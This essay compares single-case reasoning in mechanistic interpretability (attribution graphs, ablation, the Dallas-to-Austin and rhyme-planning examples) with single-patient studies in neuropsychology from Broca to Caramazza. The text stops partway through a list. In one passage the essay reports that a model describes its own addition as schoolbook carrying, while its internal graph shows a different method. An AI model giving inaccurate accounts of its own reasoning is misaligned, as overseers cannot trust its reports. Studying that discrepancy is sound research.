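# How much evidence a single worked example provides in mechanistic interpretability

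## What a single patient and a single prompt are evidence about

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network, usually a language model, arrives at its outputs. Researchers examine the network's internal parts and alter them to see what changes. Some of the field's best-known results are worked examples, which are detailed accounts of how a model produced its output on one prompt. These accounts usually include experiments in which the researchers interfere with the model while it processes that prompt.

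Neuropsychology, which studies the mind through the effects of brain damage, has relied on single cases for much longer than interpretability has. A case is one patient in neuropsychology and one model processing one prompt in interpretability. Researchers in both fields want to generalize beyond the case they studied, but it is hard to know how far the evidence allows them to.

### From a prompt to the next word

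Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model first converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the vector at each position in the text. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary. To write more than one token, it appends the chosen token to the prompt and runs again.

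Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a weight for each earlier position and copies across a transformed version of the vectors in proportion to those weights. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by learned weights to get a large set of numbers, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a reweighted version of the result back to the vector. Each number in that middle set is the activity of one neuron. Heads, MLP blocks and neurons are all components of the model, meaning that a researcher can alter one without altering the others.

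Many of a model's neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes neurons poor units for an explanation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives a common explanation for this, called superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many neurons. The researchers therefore train a second network to redescribe the model's activity using a far larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as being inside an acronym. For a small 18-layer model, they trained sets of between 300,000 and 10 million features, with roughly a hundred active at any one token.

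Features are easier to interpret than neurons, but Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, that features come from a separate training process, whereas neurons and attention heads are part of the model as built. The training setup and chance both affect which features that process produces, and the features may not be faithful to what the original model does.

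### Altering a model to see what its parts do

A feature that is active whenever the model writes an acronym may have nothing to do with producing it. Researchers test whether it does by intervening on the model's components. Ablation switches a component off or replaces its activity with a neutral value, such as its average over many inputs. Activation patching copies a component's activity from one run of the model into another.

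Suppose a model completes the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" with the right acronym, and a researcher suspects that one attention head carries the initial of "Digital". The researcher runs the model on a second prompt with "Regional" in place of "Digital", saves that head's activity, and inserts it into a run on the original prompt. If the model now tends to write an R where the D should be, the head was carrying the letter. The usual measure of such a result is the indirect effect, which Mueller and colleagues define for any quantity *m* that the researcher cares about, here the probability of the correct acronym:

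indirect effect = *m* with the component left alone − *m* with the component set to the substitute value

If the probability drops from 0.8 to 0.3, the indirect effect is 0.5. This number depends on the substituted value as well as on the component. Mueller and colleagues stress that different components appear important depending on whether the researcher inserts a zero, an average, random noise or a value from another prompt. So even a finding about one prompt is relative to the comparison the researcher chose.

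A circuit is a set of components or features, with their connections, that together produce a behaviour. Researchers can look for one using an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt.

The acronym above comes from a real attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model continued it with "DAG". No such organisation exists, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answer. Each arrow's weight in the graph is the activity of the feature at its start multiplied by the strength of the connection, and the weights of the arrows arriving at a feature add up to its total input. The three main paths began at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", and each led to features that promote that word's first letter in the correct position. Those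 features fed another that promotes "DAG" as a whole. Other features, active when the text is in the middle of an acronym, also promoted the answer.

This picture is heavily simplified. The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth, but it often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The published diagram then groups similar features together. The method also holds the attention weights fixed, so the graph shows what information moved between words but not why it moved. "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and the researchers guess that its main effect is on the attention weights, which the method cannot detect.

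A more basic difficulty is that the graph describes a replacement model, in which learned features stand in for the original MLP blocks. Run on its own, the best replacement for the 18-layer model produced the same top token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the set contained only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. For any single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add a correction that makes the two models agree exactly, but, as they acknowledge, the models can still reach the same output by different routes. They compare the corrected model to an approximation of a curve near one point, which is accurate there but drifts away from the curve further out. To check a graph, they push the original model's activity in the direction of a chosen feature and see whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.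 Across their prompts, the results were generally qualitatively consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

### What neuropsychology learns from a damaged brain

Neuropsychologists usually cannot choose which part of a brain is damaged. They study patients after a stroke, an accident or an operation, and test which abilities each patient has lost and which remain intact.

The founding example is Louis Victor Leborgne, a patient at the Bicêtre hospital near Paris who for 21 years had said almost nothing but the syllable "tan". He seemed to understand most of what people said to him and answered with gestures. In April 1861 he came under the care of the surgeon Paul Broca and died within days. Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe and concluded that it had caused the loss of speech. The physician Ernest Auburtin had already been arguing at the Anthropological Society of Paris that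 speech depends on the frontal lobes, and had offered to give up the idea if anyone could show him one well-described patient who had lost speech without frontal damage.

Leborgne's case did not settle the matter. Lorch (2011), in *Re-examining Paul Broca's initial presentation of M. Leborgne*, went through the Society's proceedings and found that the case attracted little attention at the time. The anatomist Louis Pierre Gratiolet, who spoke straight after Broca, returned to brain size, rejected any division of labour in the brain, and did not mention Leborgne.

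Broca's next patient was Lelong, an 84-year-old with five words left and damage in roughly the same place. Sources differ on how many more followed. Lundh (2024), in *Person, Population, Mechanism*, quotes the neuroscientist Eric Kandel, who writes that Broca examined the brains of eight other patients and found a similar lesion in the left frontal lobe of each. Paris Descartes University's *Paul BROCA* reports eight patients in all by April 1863 and 25 by the middle of that year, all with damage on the left. *Language and language disorders* reports ten further cases in 1863. By any of these counts, Broca had studied several patients, and Lundh treats this as an example of a distinct way of reasoning, which starts from individuals studied one at a time and works outwards to people in general. A survey or a clinical trial starts from a population instead.

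The description of Leborgne has also changed. Broca preserved the brain whole instead of dissecting it, so he could report mainly what showed on the surface. In 2007 Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues published detailed scans of the preserved brains of Leborgne and Lelong in *Paul Broca's historic cases*. Leborgne's damage ran far deeper than the surface lesion. It had destroyed the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the frontal lobe, and the whole length of a major bundle of fibres joining the front of the brain to the back. Lelong's lesion spared the front part of what textbooks now call Broca's area. Broca was right that these men had frontal damage and could not speak, but which part of the damage caused their loss of speech was still open to revision 146 years later.

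Thiebaut de Schotten, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2015) warn in *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* that the place where damage produces a symptom need not be the place that performs the lost function. A lesion can disconnect two healthy regions or disturb a distant one. Similarly, when ablating an attention head impairs a behavior, that head need not be the component that performs it.

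Another well-known patient, Henry Molaison (H.M.), had severe epilepsy. A surgeon removed tissue from the inner part of both his temporal lobes, which eased the seizures but left him unable to form new long-term memories. He could still hold information in mind for about 30 seconds, which suggested that short-term and long-term memory depend on different parts of the brain.

Anyone who argues from H.M. to human memory assumes that his brain was built like other people's before the operation. Neuropsychologists have since formally spelled out this assumption and several others, and many of them think the argument is a good one. Cubelli and Della Sala (2017), in *Looking back to go forward*, trace progress in every area of neuropsychology to particular patients, and hold that single cases are the right evidence for how mental processes fit together. But several journals had begun to discourage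 such reports by then, and only 10 of the 137 research reports on human participants that their own journal, *Cortex*, published in 2016 focused on single cases.

H.M. took part in many experiments, so his one case contains many observations across many tasks. One prompt is closer to a single question put to a single patient. Unlike Broca, however, an interpretability researcher can choose the damage, confine it to one neuron, undo it, and compare the damaged model with the same model intact.

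### Four levels of claim

A researcher may offer one example in support of claims of very different breadth. The four claims below differ in this way, and all are based on the acronym example that Ameisen and colleagues use to explain their method. The first reports what they found, and the other three are claims someone might be tempted to add.

1. What happened on this prompt: the 18-layer model wrote "DAG" by combining separate contributions from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each promoting its own initial.
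2. What this model does on prompts of this kind: the 18-layer model completes the acronyms of organisations by combining one contribution from each word.
3. How this model is organised in general: the 18-layer model builds its answers, in acronyms and elsewhere, out of pieces that it computes separately and then combines.
4. What other models do: other language models complete acronyms in this way too.

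Broader claims need more evidence. For a claim about one prompt, a graph and some well-chosen interventions on that prompt may be enough, if they rule out other routes to the same output.

Testing the claim about prompts of the same kind requires other prompts, and the researchers must first decide what "the same kind" covers. It might include real organisations whose acronyms the model has seen thousands of times, or names with an "of" in the middle that the acronym skips. They then have to measure the mechanism's prevalence, which is the share of those prompts in which it is present. Prevalence can't be measured from a single graph. Interpretability researchers already distinguish local explanations of one output from global explanations of a behaviour across examples. Mueller and colleagues list generality among the marks of a good explanation, and add that few studies measure it because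 doing so requires test examples unlike the ones the researchers started from.

A claim about the model's general organisation has to hold on tasks unrelated to acronyms. Studying the connections between features directly might be a shortcut, since these are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried this and found that the connections were often harder to interpret than the graphs for single prompts, because many of the weights reflect interference between features. The approach did work for the addition of small numbers.

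To extend a finding to other models, researchers have to start again with each one, because a particular head or feature in one network has no labelled counterpart in the next. They first have to define what would count as finding the same mechanism there. Researchers also don't have to establish the four levels in order. A team could test the acronym mechanism in ten models without making a claim about how any of them is organised in general.

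Strong evidence about a group also doesn't settle what happened in one member. Lundh makes this point about clinical trials, which can show that a treatment works on average without showing which patients it helped or why. Likewise, the mechanism that produces most acronyms may not be the one that produced "DAG". A worked example gives stronger evidence than such averages about the details of one case. It is still an open question how far up these four levels those details can support a claim.

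## What one case can establish without any other

The first of those four claims, about what happened on a single prompt, needs the least evidence but still takes a good deal of work to establish. For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin".

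A person would probably answer this in two steps, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. The model might do something similar while producing one word. Or it might have learned from similar sentences in its training data that "capital" and "Dallas" go with "Austin", without using the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Both routes lead to the same output, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell them apart.

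### Tracing the Dallas prompt

As with the acronym example, the graph describes a replacement model rather than the original. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers trained 30 million features, about 235 of them active at a typical token. Ameisen and colleagues report that these features reproduced the MLP outputs with a normalized error of roughly 22%. The graph also includes error nodes, which contain whatever the features failed to reproduce and so make the two models agree on a given prompt. Nobody can interpret these nodes, and no arrows lead into them. Sometimes they hide everything of interest. When Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why a model refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

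The method again freezes attention, which lets the researchers calculate exactly how one feature affects another but leaves the attention itself unexplained.

Next, the researchers label the features by reading the texts on which each one is active, and merge those that play a similar role. One of the features in the "Texas" group, for example, responds to law and government in Texas. Its legal meaning seems irrelevant to this prompt, so the researchers group the feature with the others. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this grouping is somewhat subjective, and none of the automated methods they tried could replace it. However, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured the effects of any intervention, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

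In the finished diagram, the two-step route begins with "Dallas" features, which promote "Texas" features. "Capital" features promote a group labelled "say a capital", which makes the name of some capital more likely. "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin", which raises the probability of the right answer. The graph also contains arrows directly from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, which form the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model used both routes at once, and they report finding several parallel routes on almost every prompt they investigated.

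### Which results could have come out differently

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on that model. They first inhibited one group of features at a time by setting each feature in the group to a negative multiple of its normal activity. Inhibiting "Dallas" reduced the activity of "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" reduced "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model produced words that were not capitals.

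To find features for a different state, they ran the prompt again with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and got a similar graph, with "California" in the position of "Texas". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Some of these results were more informative than others because of how the interventions work. The researchers choose a final layer for each intervention. They hold the MLP outputs up to that layer at values calculated in advance from the original run and the intended change, and let the model compute freely after it. Suppose the graph has an arrow from feature A to feature B, and both lie in the controlled layers. Suppressing A must then change B by the predicted amount, because the arrow and the intervention come from the same calculation. Ameisen and colleagues say that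 this effect comes "for free", and that the real test is what happens further along. If B excites C, and C raises the probability of a word, then C and the word's probability should change too. They might not, either because the link from B to C exists only in the replacement model or because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm it.

The fall in "Texas" activity after inhibiting "Dallas" may be at least partly guaranteed, depending on the layers involved, but the change in the answer is not. Lindsey and colleagues treat effects on the output as their most important validation. The swap to California is probably the most convincing of these experiments, because a disrupted model could go wrong in many ways, very few of which would produce "Sacramento".

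The researchers still had some freedom in how they ran these tests. Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of intervention strengths as somewhat ad hoc, and they typically try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero is often not enough to change the output, and inserted features often need to be far more active than usual. In the Dallas example, swapping in places that were not US states took stronger interventions than swapping in other states. Such strong interventions show that the "Texas" features can control the answer, but they are weaker evidence of how much the answer depended on those features rather than the shortcut when the model ran without intervention.

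Ameisen and colleagues also tested the reliability of graphs across 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph and compared the results with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of one feature on another was 0.72. In a separate test, the replacement model and the original responded similarly one layer after a disturbance, but the differences grew considerably over subsequent layers. Graphs therefore seem more trustworthy for short chains of influence than for long ones.

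### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. They describe these examples as "existence proofs" that certain mechanisms operate in certain contexts. They also call them a biased sample, which matters for any claim about how common the mechanisms are.

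One of the best-known examples in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" is a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They took this as evidence that the model plans its rhymes.

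"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems investigated. As the paper points out, the model may not always plan, or the trained features may not include the word it was planning. The method's success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model plans. When the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. This suggests that such features can steer most poems, but it doesn't show whether the model would have planned those lines without the intervention.

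### A second look at the same prompts

In July 2025, a largely overlapping team published a way to explain attention instead of freezing it. The method relies on the fact that a head's attention score depends on a product of two vectors, one from the current position and one from an earlier position. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ (feature *i* at the current position) × (feature *j* at the earlier position) × (a weight set by the head for that pair) + bias and error terms

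The largest terms indicate why the head attended where it did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to several prompts that the original graphs did not explain.

One case was a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with B as the correct answer. The original graph showed little more than that the model answered "B" because there was a "B" in the prompt. The new analysis found heads that attend to "correct answer" features, which were active on the option containing 1945. This matched a mechanism the researchers had already guessed. But they still couldn't work out how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the relevant inputs.

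In another prompt, the team asked the model in French for the opposite of "petit" (small). They had suspected that certain heads turn a concept into its opposite, and they found a small set of heads linking "small" to "large". When they inhibited the "opposite" features that these heads respond to, the model gave synonyms of "petit" instead.

A third example shows why the results of interventions can be hard to interpret. After the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". To disrupt this, the researchers had to alter between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones are disrupted. If so, a component can matter in a normal run even if removing it changes little.

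Something similar happened with Leborgne's brain, when researchers used a better instrument and had to change their description of a case they thought they knew. Here the new description mostly filled gaps in the old one, which counts in the old one's favour. But it covered the same prompts, so it added detail but no new cases.

### Ten tests of one case

Suppose a team performs ten interventions on the Dallas prompt and all ten turn out as predicted. This is good evidence that the model used the two-step route on that prompt. But the ten results together count as only one piece of evidence that the model usually works this way, because they all come from the same prompt.

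To see why, let *p* be the prevalence of the mechanism among prompts of this kind, and assume that the researchers drew their prompt at random. Let *a* be the probability of getting those ten results if the mechanism is present on the prompt, and *b* the probability of getting them if it is absent. Then:

probability of the results = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Each successful intervention makes *b* smaller relative to *a*, until the second term is negligible and what remains is proportional to *p*. At that point the researchers know that the mechanism was present on one randomly drawn prompt, and an eleventh intervention adds no information about *p*. A mechanism present on only one prompt in ten would produce the same run of successes if the chosen prompt happened to be one that has it. In practice the evidence about *p* is weaker still, because the Dallas prompt was not drawn at random.

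The extra tests are still useful. Explaining one particular output, such as a serious mistake, requires more tests of the same case. The Oakland prompt, however, counts as a second case, though one very similar to the first, because Lindsey and colleagues built a separate graph for it and found the same arrangement.

### Would the answer have been different?

Explanations of a single output usually involve a counterfactual. Saying that the model answered "Austin" because of its "Texas" features suggests that it would have answered differently without them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers mostly cannot verify such claims.

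Joshi and colleagues draw on a hierarchy of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the Dallas example, the question at the lowest level is whether "Texas" features tend to be active when the model writes "Austin". At the middle level, it is whether suppressing them changes the output on average over some set of prompts. At the top level, it is whether suppressing them would have changed the output on this particular run. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) makes the same distinction between interventions, which concern a population, and counterfactuals, which concern an individual. Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at the next level up. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence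 supported. They attribute this to the field's immature vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual has three steps: inferring the background conditions from what happened, changing the variable of interest, and working out the new result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have written if its activity at layer 5 had been what it is for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that activation patching carries out the second step but lacks the causal model needed for the first and third.

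The first step is hard with a patient like Leborgne, because nobody can recover everything that affected his speech or run his life again without the lesion. There is much less to infer with a neural network, because the input and the intervention together fix every internal value and the output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) states that "There is no extra randomness inside the network". *The Hydra Effect* (2023) likewise treats a transformer as a causal model whose internal states follow from its context. The researcher knows the input and has the whole network, so the network can serve as the causal model. To answer the Eiffel Tower question, they can insert the Colosseum activity at layer 5 and run the rest of the model.

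Randomness enters when a model samples each word according to its probabilities, but a researcher who saved the random numbers can reuse them. If only the text was saved, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives a method for inferring random values that would have produced it. The researcher then holds those values fixed while changing the model.

The objection therefore seems too strong for a precisely specified change to a single run, but it has more force when the claim is about concepts. To test what would have happened had the model not represented Texas, researchers have to decide which features count as representing Texas, what to replace them with, and whether attention may adjust, and different choices may give different answers. The changes can also be unnatural. To make the model give synonyms instead of opposites, Lindsey and colleagues had to insert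 "synonym" features at six times the activity they reach on a prompt that asks for a synonym. The rerun shows what the model does in that state, which ordinary prompts may never produce.

One alternative is to change the input and run the network unaltered, as *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) does in its counterfactual ablations. Every internal state is then one that some input produces. For the Dallas prompt, this could mean, for example, replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland". But that changes both the shortcut and the two-step route, so it can't separate them.

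### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Even if researchers could answer every counterfactual question about a run, more than one explanation might fit the answers. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem, which they call non-identifiability, in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

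They began by looking for circuits, here meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour by themselves. For a circuit *S* and the full network *g*, they define:

circuit error = 1 − (the share of inputs on which *S* and *g* give the same output)

Many different circuits had zero error, and each had several consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from a candidate algorithm and searching for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They tried two algorithms, and each matched the network perfectly in more than one place.

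More cases would not have solved this problem, because XOR has only four possible inputs. The Dallas example could have a similar problem. The features labelled "Texas" may represent Texas along with several facts about it, including its capital. Replacing them with the equivalent features for California would still produce "Sacramento", but much of the supposed second step would already have happened. The swap rules out an account in which the model relied on the shortcut alone and the "Texas" features did nothing, but it doesn't establish which of the remaining accounts is correct.

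It is unclear how far results from such tiny networks apply to language models, although a larger network presumably offers more candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. If its purpose is to predict or control the model, several might do equally well. Understanding what the model is actually doing will require stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that support the same explanation. Until then, it is safer to describe a circuit as *a* mechanism that can produce the behaviour than as *the* mechanism.

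### Existence and refutation

One case can settle two kinds of general claim. A single instance proves a claim that something exists, and a single exception disproves a claim that something always holds.

Cognitive neuropsychologists have made good use of exceptions. Some people with brain damage can no longer read made-up words aloud, a condition called phonological dyslexia. They also tend to do badly on spoken tasks that involve manipulating sounds, such as picking out the first sound of a word. One theory is that a general problem with speech sounds causes the reading problem. In support, Crisp and Lambon Ralph found that reading made-up words and manipulating sounds were correlated abilities in a group of patients who read made-up words poorly.

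*On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology* (Nickels, Howard and Best, 2012) checks this theory against two patients, M.M.G. and H.B. Both had trouble repeating made-up words, remembering strings of digits, and manipulating sounds. M.M.G. was also poor at reading made-up words, as the theory predicts. H.B. read them with normal accuracy and speed, even though his problem with sounds was as severe as M.M.G.'s. So an impairment of this kind does not necessarily cause the reading problem.

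It could still cause it in some patients, or in most, and H.B.'s case alone can't show how many. His case also doesn't explain the correlation. Nickels and colleagues mention a suggestion that the causation runs the other way. Healthy people use their knowledge of spelling to help them manipulate sounds, so losing that knowledge could make both tasks harder.

They also insist that an exception must be robust. A patient might succeed on a task by using an unusual strategy, or fail because they were having a bad day, so the researcher should test again to rule out both. In their view, accepting every apparent exception is no better than rejecting them all. Some theories make predictions that no single patient can contradict. One model of speech production implied that two types of error should rise and fall together across patients, so testing it required a series of patients.

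The Dallas prompt supports the claim that, at least once, Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answer through an intermediate state associated with Texas. Changing that state changed the answer accordingly. The case also refutes the view that the model answers every such question by a shortcut alone, skipping the intermediate step.

Another example from Lindsey and colleagues works more like H.B. When they asked the model to add 36 and 59, its graph contained one pathway that estimated the sum and another that computed the last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before. If the graph is right, this example shows that the model's descriptions of its own arithmetic are not always accurate, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong.

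Robustness means something slightly different for a model, because the same input and intervention give the same result each time. The main risk is that the tools are at fault, which makes some exceptions much more credible than others. H.B. was a credible exception because his examiners could observe him doing something the theory ruled out. By contrast, a poem in which researchers find no planned word is weak evidence against the claim that the model always plans its rhymes, because their features may have missed the plan. A refutation that depends on failing to find a mechanism needs independent evidence that the method would have found it if it existed.

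## The assumptions that carry an inference from one patient to everyone

The patient H.B. read made-up words normally despite a severe problem with speech sounds. This counts against a theory about people in general only if H.B.'s reading system was like everyone else's before the brain damage. The neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza tried to spell out the assumptions behind this kind of inference. He also argued, in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems* (Caramazza, 1986), that under these assumptions only studies of single patients support valid inferences about normal minds. Critics objected, and McCloskey and Caramazza (1988) answered them in *Theory and methodology in cognitive neuropsychology*.

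### Why not average over patients?

Kosslyn and Intriligator (1992), in *Is Cognitive Neuropsychology Plausible?*, disagree with Caramazza but give a compact version of the argument. Let M be the normal cognitive system and L a patient's lesion. The damaged system is then:

M* = M + L

L is a functional lesion, a description of the processing the patient has lost, such as the ability to turn letters into sounds. A brain scan doesn't show this, so the researcher has to work out both M and L from the patient's performance on tests. If M is the same for everyone, then one patient has the system M + L₁ and the next has M + L₂. An average over these patients describes M plus an average lesion, which only makes sense if the lesions are alike. To find that out, the researcher has to study each patient individually, and after that there is little reason to average.

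Suppose one patient gets every function word (such as "the" or "of") right and every word ending wrong, while another does the reverse. They average 50% on both, which describes neither patient. According to *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology* (2025), neuropsychologists came to prefer single cases because a group's mean may reflect only some of its members, or none.

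Caramazza and Coltheart (2006) calculate in *Cognitive Neuropsychology twenty years on* that a system with *n* components and *m* pathways between them has 2^(*n*+*m*) possible patterns of damage, if damage can knock out each component and pathway independently. With ten of each, that is about a million patterns. They put the probability that two consecutive patients have the same pattern at 1 in 2^(*n*+*m*). This assumes that every pattern is equally common, which is unlikely, since strokes tend to affect the areas that particular arteries supply. But there are so many possible patterns that a shared diagnosis is still weak evidence of a shared lesion.

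Broca's aphasia, a loss of fluent speech, illustrates the problem. In 1976 Caramazza and Edgar Zurif attributed it to damage to a single grammar system used both to understand sentences and to construct them. Researchers then found patients who had trouble only with understanding and others who had trouble only with constructing, so damage to a single system could not explain every case. Among patients who had trouble constructing sentences, some had problems with function words but not word endings, and others had the opposite pattern. Caramazza and Coltheart accept that group studies are useful when research in an area begins, but they expect single-case studies to replace them as the area matures.

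### The four assumptions

Authors name and divide the assumptions slightly differently. Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017), in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, list functional modularity, anatomical modularity, universality and transparency.

Functional modularity means that the mind consists of components that do different jobs. For example, many theories of reading include one component that recognises familiar words and another that converts letters into sounds. Some neuropsychologists, including Max Coltheart, hold a strong version of this view that comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Caramazza assumes only that the components are relatively autonomous.

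Anatomical modularity means that brain damage can impair one of these components and leave others intact. Caramazza called this fractionation. The patients who lost function words but kept word endings are an example. If every lesion affected both, patients could not show that the two depend on different components.

Universality means that healthy people do not differ qualitatively in how their minds are organised. If some healthy adults sounded out every word while others recognised words by sight, a patient who could no longer sound out words would provide evidence about the first group only. Caramazza and Coltheart point out that psychologists who run experiments on healthy volunteers also assume universality when they generalise to everyone else.

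Transparency is the assumption that a damaged mind is a normal mind with some parts missing or impaired. Coltheart calls this subtractivity, and Fischer-Baum and Campana treat the two terms as synonyms. In Coltheart's version, damage can remove boxes and arrows from a diagram of the mind but can't add any. If a patient learned to read again after a stroke by a method that no healthy reader uses, the patient's mistakes would be evidence about that method rather than about normal reading.

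### What follows if the assumptions hold

Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, stated these assumptions mathematically to see what researchers could learn under them. He represents a theory of the mind as a graph with inputs, outputs, and components in between. All healthy people share the same graph, and every patient has that graph with some parts deleted. Glymour also assumes that a task fails if any of its pathways is broken, and that every possible pattern of damage eventually appears in some patient.

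One of the examples has two inputs, say heard words and written words, and two outputs, say speech and writing, which gives four tasks. One theory is that all four tasks go through a single hub. Another is that each task has its own direct connection. Suppose a patient can repeat heard words and copy written words but can't read aloud. If there were a hub, the repetition would show that the route from the hub to speech was intact, and the copying would show the same for the route from written words to the hub. Reading aloud would use only those two routes, so the patient should be able to do that too. Since the patient can't, this one case rules out the hub.

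Under these assumptions, Glymour finds several of Caramazza's claims essentially correct. The important evidence is which combinations of lost and preserved abilities occur in individuals. But some graphs allow the same combinations as others, for example when one contains an extra component that makes no difference. Studying more patients cannot distinguish such graphs.

The result also depends on damage being all or nothing. If partial damage to the hub disrupts only the task that demands the most of it, and that task is reading aloud, then the patient above could still have a hub. Glymour calls the enterprise "hopeless" if damage can be partial in this way, unless researchers already know which tasks demand the most of each component.

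### The case for groups

Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989), in *The case against the case against group studies*, rejected the claim that only single-patient studies are acceptable. They considered the debate over groups and single cases unproductive and thought it more useful to ask how researchers should form abstractions relevant to a theory. Their objection has some force, because single-case researchers also ignore differences. A patient's test score is an average over many items, and the patient may not have handled them all in the same way.

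Robertson, Knight and colleagues (1993), in *Cognitive Neuropsychology Is More Than Single-Case Studies*, argued that group studies are the best way to study modularity. They also wanted researchers to use several methods and different populations to test whether patients' brains had reorganised, rather than assume they had not. A single patient's test scores probably could not settle that question without other evidence.

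The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice reviewed the four assumptions in 2015 and described a potential pitfall for each. Fischer-Baum and Campana report that he argued the universality assumption doesn't account for important differences between people's minds before brain damage. But Shallice held that two of the four pitfalls also affect group studies, and that researchers can avoid the other two or test for them indirectly. Group studies have other pitfalls too. Shallice recommended using each method to check the other, and still considered single cases a critical part of the field.

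Fischer-Baum and Campana defend single-case studies with a similar reply. A standard brain-imaging study averages activity over a group of healthy people, which assumes both kinds of modularity as well as universality. Anyone who rejects single-case studies because people's minds may differ should have doubts about these imaging studies too. *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* likewise argues that a group study of patients who lost one ability and kept another is no better than a single case at showing that the pattern is universal or even common.

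### Does damage change the rest of the system?

Of these assumptions, only transparency is specific to research on damaged minds, and it has attracted some of the strongest criticism. Kosslyn and Intriligator call it "patently false". Most connections between areas of the cortex run in both directions, so damage to one area changes the inputs to others, and the patient's behaviour may come from intact parts interacting unusually.

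Kosslyn and colleagues tested a patient, RV, whose left frontal lobe was damaged. A scan also showed reduced activity further back in the left hemisphere, in an area that helps to encode shapes. RV had to compare shapes made by filling in cells of a grid and, unlike healthy people, took longer as the shapes became more complex. When the researchers removed the grid lines, complexity stopped mattering, but RV was no faster overall. Covering the shapes without grids in random visual noise did not bring the effect back. The lack of overall speedup and the noise result count against the explanation that the grid lines had overloaded an impaired component for encoding visual features such as lines and corners.

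Kosslyn and Intriligator suggest that the damage had slowed RV's shape system so much that an intact system for encoding locations finished first. This system treated each shape as a list of filled cells, so shapes with more cells took longer. In healthy people it is too slow to affect the answer.

This is a good argument against assuming that a patient's behaviour is normal behaviour minus one contribution. It does not refute subtractivity as Coltheart defined it, though, because the location system was there all along. Fischer-Baum and Campana make this distinction in general terms. They describe four things that could happen to a function when the region that performs it is destroyed:

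- The function is lost, although the patient may rely more on other pathways that already existed.
- Another region takes the function over and continues to do its own job equally well.
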